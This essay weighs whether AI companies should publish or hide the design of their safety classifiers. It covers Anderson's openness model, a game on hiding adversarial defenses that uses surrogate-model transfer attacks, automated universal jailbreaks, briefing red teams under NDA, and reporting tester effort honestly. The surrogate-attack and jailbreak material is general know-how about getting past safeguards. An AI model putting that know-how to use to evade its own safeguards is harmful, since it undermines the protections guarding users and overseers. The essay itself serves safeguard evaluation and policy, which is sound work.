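Publishing a design helps attackers as well as defenders, and advocates of secrecy say attackers gain more. Swire's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) suggests weighing the two effects for each piece of information. Open-source programmers publish their code because many users can find and fix its flaws, while attackers could usually study the program anyway. An army hides its battle plans because revealing them would help the enemy far more than its own side.

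Some details of an AI safeguard are safer to publish than others. Announcing that a filter exists tells customers and researchers what protects the system, and it gives attackers little because a blocked request would soon reveal the filter anyway. A list of unfixed weaknesses would be very useful to attackers, and most outsiders could do nothing about them, since only the company can change its classifiers. Hall and colleagues cite a similar warning from the security writer Bruce Schneier, that open source improves security only if people study the code and developers fix the bugs promptly. But other AI companies can learn from a published design, and Hall and colleagues point out that a flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes an attack on it.

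The security engineer Ross Anderson analysed the balance between openness and secrecy mathematically in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002). He started from the finding that the more a large program has been tested, the longer it takes to find the next bug. After t hours of testing and repair, further searching finds flaws at a rate of about K/t per hour, where K is a constant.

Suppose that hiding the design slows everyone's search for flaws by a factor of λ. The developer's t hours of testing then achieve only what t/λ hours would with a public design, so more flaws remain, and a searcher who knew the design would find them at a rate of λK/t. The attacker doesn't know the design, so he searches λ times slower and finds flaws at a rate of K/t, the same as if the design had been public. In this ideal case, openness helps both sides equally. Anderson thought that the real differences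 come from whatever makes the effect unequal for the two sides.

An AI company can gain an advantage by telling its testers the design while keeping it from the public. The table applies the same formula with invented numbers: K is 1, the testers work for 1,000 hours, and not knowing the design makes searching four times slower.

| | Attacker's average time per flaw if he knows the design | If he doesn't |
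|---|---|---|
| Testers knew the design | 1,000 hours | 4,000 hours |
| Testers didn't know it | 250 hours | 1,000 hours |

A system is safest when its testers know how the safeguards work and attackers don't, so keeping the design secret from the public helps. Hiding it from testers weakens the system whether or not attackers know the design, because testers then find and fix fewer flaws. The worst case is when a company hides the design from its own red team and the design then leaks.

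The calculation assumes that the company fixes every flaw its testers find and creates no new ones, which is optimistic even for ordinary software. Testing could help less with a classifier that may make the same kind of mistake on many different texts.

### Classifiers are not ciphers

Cryptographers could give up secrecy because they had published ciphers that rivals attacked for years without breaking. AI developers have no classifier with a record like that. Researchers who studied a defense before attacking it have usually broken it, and in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that it says produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A company that published everything about its classifiers might lose real protection and gain little.

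This is the most persuasive argument for withholding a design, but it is also a reason to distinguish the effect of secrecy from the rest of an effort claim. If a classifier would fail soon after its design became public, secrecy accounts for much of the effort reported by testers who didn't know the design. A developer that argues its safeguards need secrecy to work can't reasonably report their strength without accounting for that secrecy.

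### A game in which hiding the defense helps

Secrecy also has some formal support. At AAMAS 2026, a conference on autonomous agents, Fenaux and colleagues presented work that treats whether to reveal a defense as a game. The defender runs an image classifier and chooses either an ordinary model or one hardened against altered images. The attacker can't query the classifier or see its weights. Instead, he makes altered images that fool a model of his own, called a surrogate, and hopes they also fool the defender's. He too can choose an ordinary or a hardened model, and his attack generally works better if his choice matches the defender's.

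Fenaux and colleagues used nine attacks and 181 models to measure how much better attacks work when the attacker knows more about the defense. The table gives the average share of ImageNet photographs that the defender's models misclassified under one of the attacks.

| | Defender's model is ordinary | Defender's model is hardened |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's surrogate is ordinary | 58.16% | 30.01% |
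| Attacker's surrogate is hardened | 34.84% | 36.41% |

The attacker wants to maximize the error rate, and the defender wants to minimize it. A defender who has to reveal his choice should pick the hardened model. The attacker then uses a hardened surrogate, and the error rate is 36.41%.

If the defender can hide his choice, he does slightly better by sometimes running the ordinary model. Let q be the probability that he does. The attacker gets the same result from either surrogate when

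58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q).

This gives a q of about 0.215 and an error rate of 36.07%, so secrecy is worth 0.34 percentage points. Across 18 combinations of attack and image collection, secrecy helped the defender in 11, by 0.02 to 1.04 points, and made no difference in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, secrecy was worth nothing on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet, or about nine of the 5,000 ImageNet test images.

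Fenaux and colleagues conclude that revealing even this much about a model can harm its security. The conclusion follows from their game, but the harm is small and depends on a rule that a defender who reveals anything must commit to one model. If the defender instead announced the 21.5% odds and kept only the outcome of each draw secret, the attacker would still get 36.07% with either surrogate, so publishing the strategy would not harm the defender. The useful secret is the random draw, which the defender can easily replace, and this fits Kerckhoffs's principle fairly well.

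The game is also a poor match for a chatbot, because users can tell there is a filter as soon as it blocks a request. No company could responsibly leave its model unguarded for a fifth of requests. The game is scored on average errors, but someone looking for weapons instructions may need only one success. At those odds, ten requests would have about a 90% chance of reaching the unguarded model at least once.

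Fenaux and colleagues found a much larger effect when the attacker guessed wrong. Against hardened models on CIFAR-10, the best attack built on an ordinary surrogate raised the error rate by 4.61 points, while the best one built on a hardened surrogate raised it by 17.19. Hiding the defense would therefore help a lot against attackers who assumed there wasn't one, but a sensible attacker would assume there was, and in the game the attacker nearly always does. Testers who wrongly assume there is no defense will make it look much stronger than it is.

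### Three separate decisions

Most of these arguments concern what a company should publish. The company also has to decide what to tell its testers, and what to assume about attackers when it reports how much effort a test took. It can easily let the first decision determine the other two. Having judged that publishing the design would be dangerous, it withholds the design from its testers too, then reports the hours they spent as a measure of the safeguards.

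Swire's comparison of gains is a sensible basis for deciding what to publish, and the answer may differ for each part of the system. Testers should know whatever attackers could plausibly learn while the company relies on the test result. How much attacker knowledge the reported effort should assume depends on who will use the figure. An engineer choosing between two filters next week may accept a figure that assumes attackers know nothing about the defense, but a regulator deciding whether a model is safe to release shouldn't.

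A company can publish only that it uses two classifiers, show its red team the full design, and report how long that team took to get past them.

### Briefing testers in confidence

To inform testers without making its safeguards public, a company writes a description of every safeguard layer, including the rules, training method and known weaknesses. The testers sign a non-disclosure agreement and read the description before they start, and their reading time counts towards the total hours. Afterwards the company publishes the topics the description covered, the total hours and the result, but keeps the description private.

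Every person who reads the description could leak it. If each tester independently had a 1% chance of leaking it within a year (an invented figure), briefing 30 testers would give about a 26% chance of at least one leak, compared with about 5% for five. This is a reasonable argument for briefing a small expert team and giving participants in any large public bounty less information.

Hurel and colleagues list controls that would reduce the risk further. A developer can vet testers, show each person only what the task requires, keep documents where they can't be copied, log each session, and make accounts expire automatically. Contracts can require testers to report breaches. The report also rates how much different kinds of access would help someone bypass a model's safety controls. It rates querying the model as high risk, evaluation results and system settings as medium, and training data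 as low. If these ratings are right, a tester with documents but no special access to the model is a manageable risk. The ratings are expert judgements that the report calls indicative, and Google supported the project.

The report found no shared international standard for giving outsiders access to frontier models. The report's controls are mainly meant to protect the developer's secrets, so a company could adopt all of them without telling the public what its testers knew.

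Outsiders would have to take the company's word that the briefing was complete and accurate, that the testers attacked the same system customers use, and that the company hadn't left out an unfavorable result. They often can't check the grading either. AI Frontiers reports that developers grade jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and have an incentive to play down their severity.

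Confidentiality agreements can make misleading effort figures harder to challenge. Anthropic's bounty for jailbreaks related to the most dangerous weapons bars participants from disclosing even fixed jailbreaks without its consent, and OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, findings and communications. A participant who thought a published figure was misleading would probably need the company's permission to explain why. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 requires no such agreement, and researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with the company.

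AI Frontiers proposes narrower agreements that would keep harmful answers and full prompts secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix. The agreements would also let researchers inform governments and other affected companies. In the longer term, it proposes an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreaks, grade them by a common standard and publish statistics such as how long each fix took. The clearinghouse would be modeled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988. It could easily also record what the finder knew about the safeguards.

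The agreement for a confidential test could let testers publish a signed statement of what they knew, how long they worked and whether they accept the company's summary. The company could also publish a cryptographic hash of the testers' briefing, a short code that is computed from the document but doesn't reveal its contents. An auditor who later read the briefing could recompute the code and confirm that nobody had changed the text. This wouldn't show that the briefing was complete, so the auditor would still have to compare it with the real system.

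### When secrecy may count towards the effort

Secrecy can delay attackers, and a developer can fairly claim that delay if it reports it separately. In the example where the uninformed test took 80 hours and the informed test took 20, the developer could report 20 hours for the safeguards and an estimated 60 for the secrecy of their design. It needs both tests to do this. If it has run only the uninformed test, it can't tell how much of the 80 hours is due to secrecy. If it has run only the informed test, it should claim 20 hours for the safeguards and nothing for secrecy.

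The 60-hour figure also needs an expiry date, because the chance of a leak grows with time. At the 5% monthly leak rate assumed earlier, the design would have about a 90% chance of still being secret after two months. At 1% a month, that chance would take about ten months to fall to 90%. Nobody knows the real rate, so any date is a judgement, and the developer should bring it forward if someone breaks into its systems or a researcher publishes a good description of the filters. Hall and colleagues argue that, for threat models in general, clearly stated assumptions let people adapt quickly when one turns out to be false.

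Finally, the developer needs a plan for a leak. The plan should specify who decides whether a leak has happened, which parts of the safeguards the developer can change and how long each change takes, and whom to inform, including anyone who relied on the 80-hour figure. From the day of the leak, the developer can claim only 20 hours until it has changed the safeguards and tested them again with informed attackers. If 20 hours would be too little to justify offering the service, the plan should also specify which features or users the developer will cut off in the meantime.
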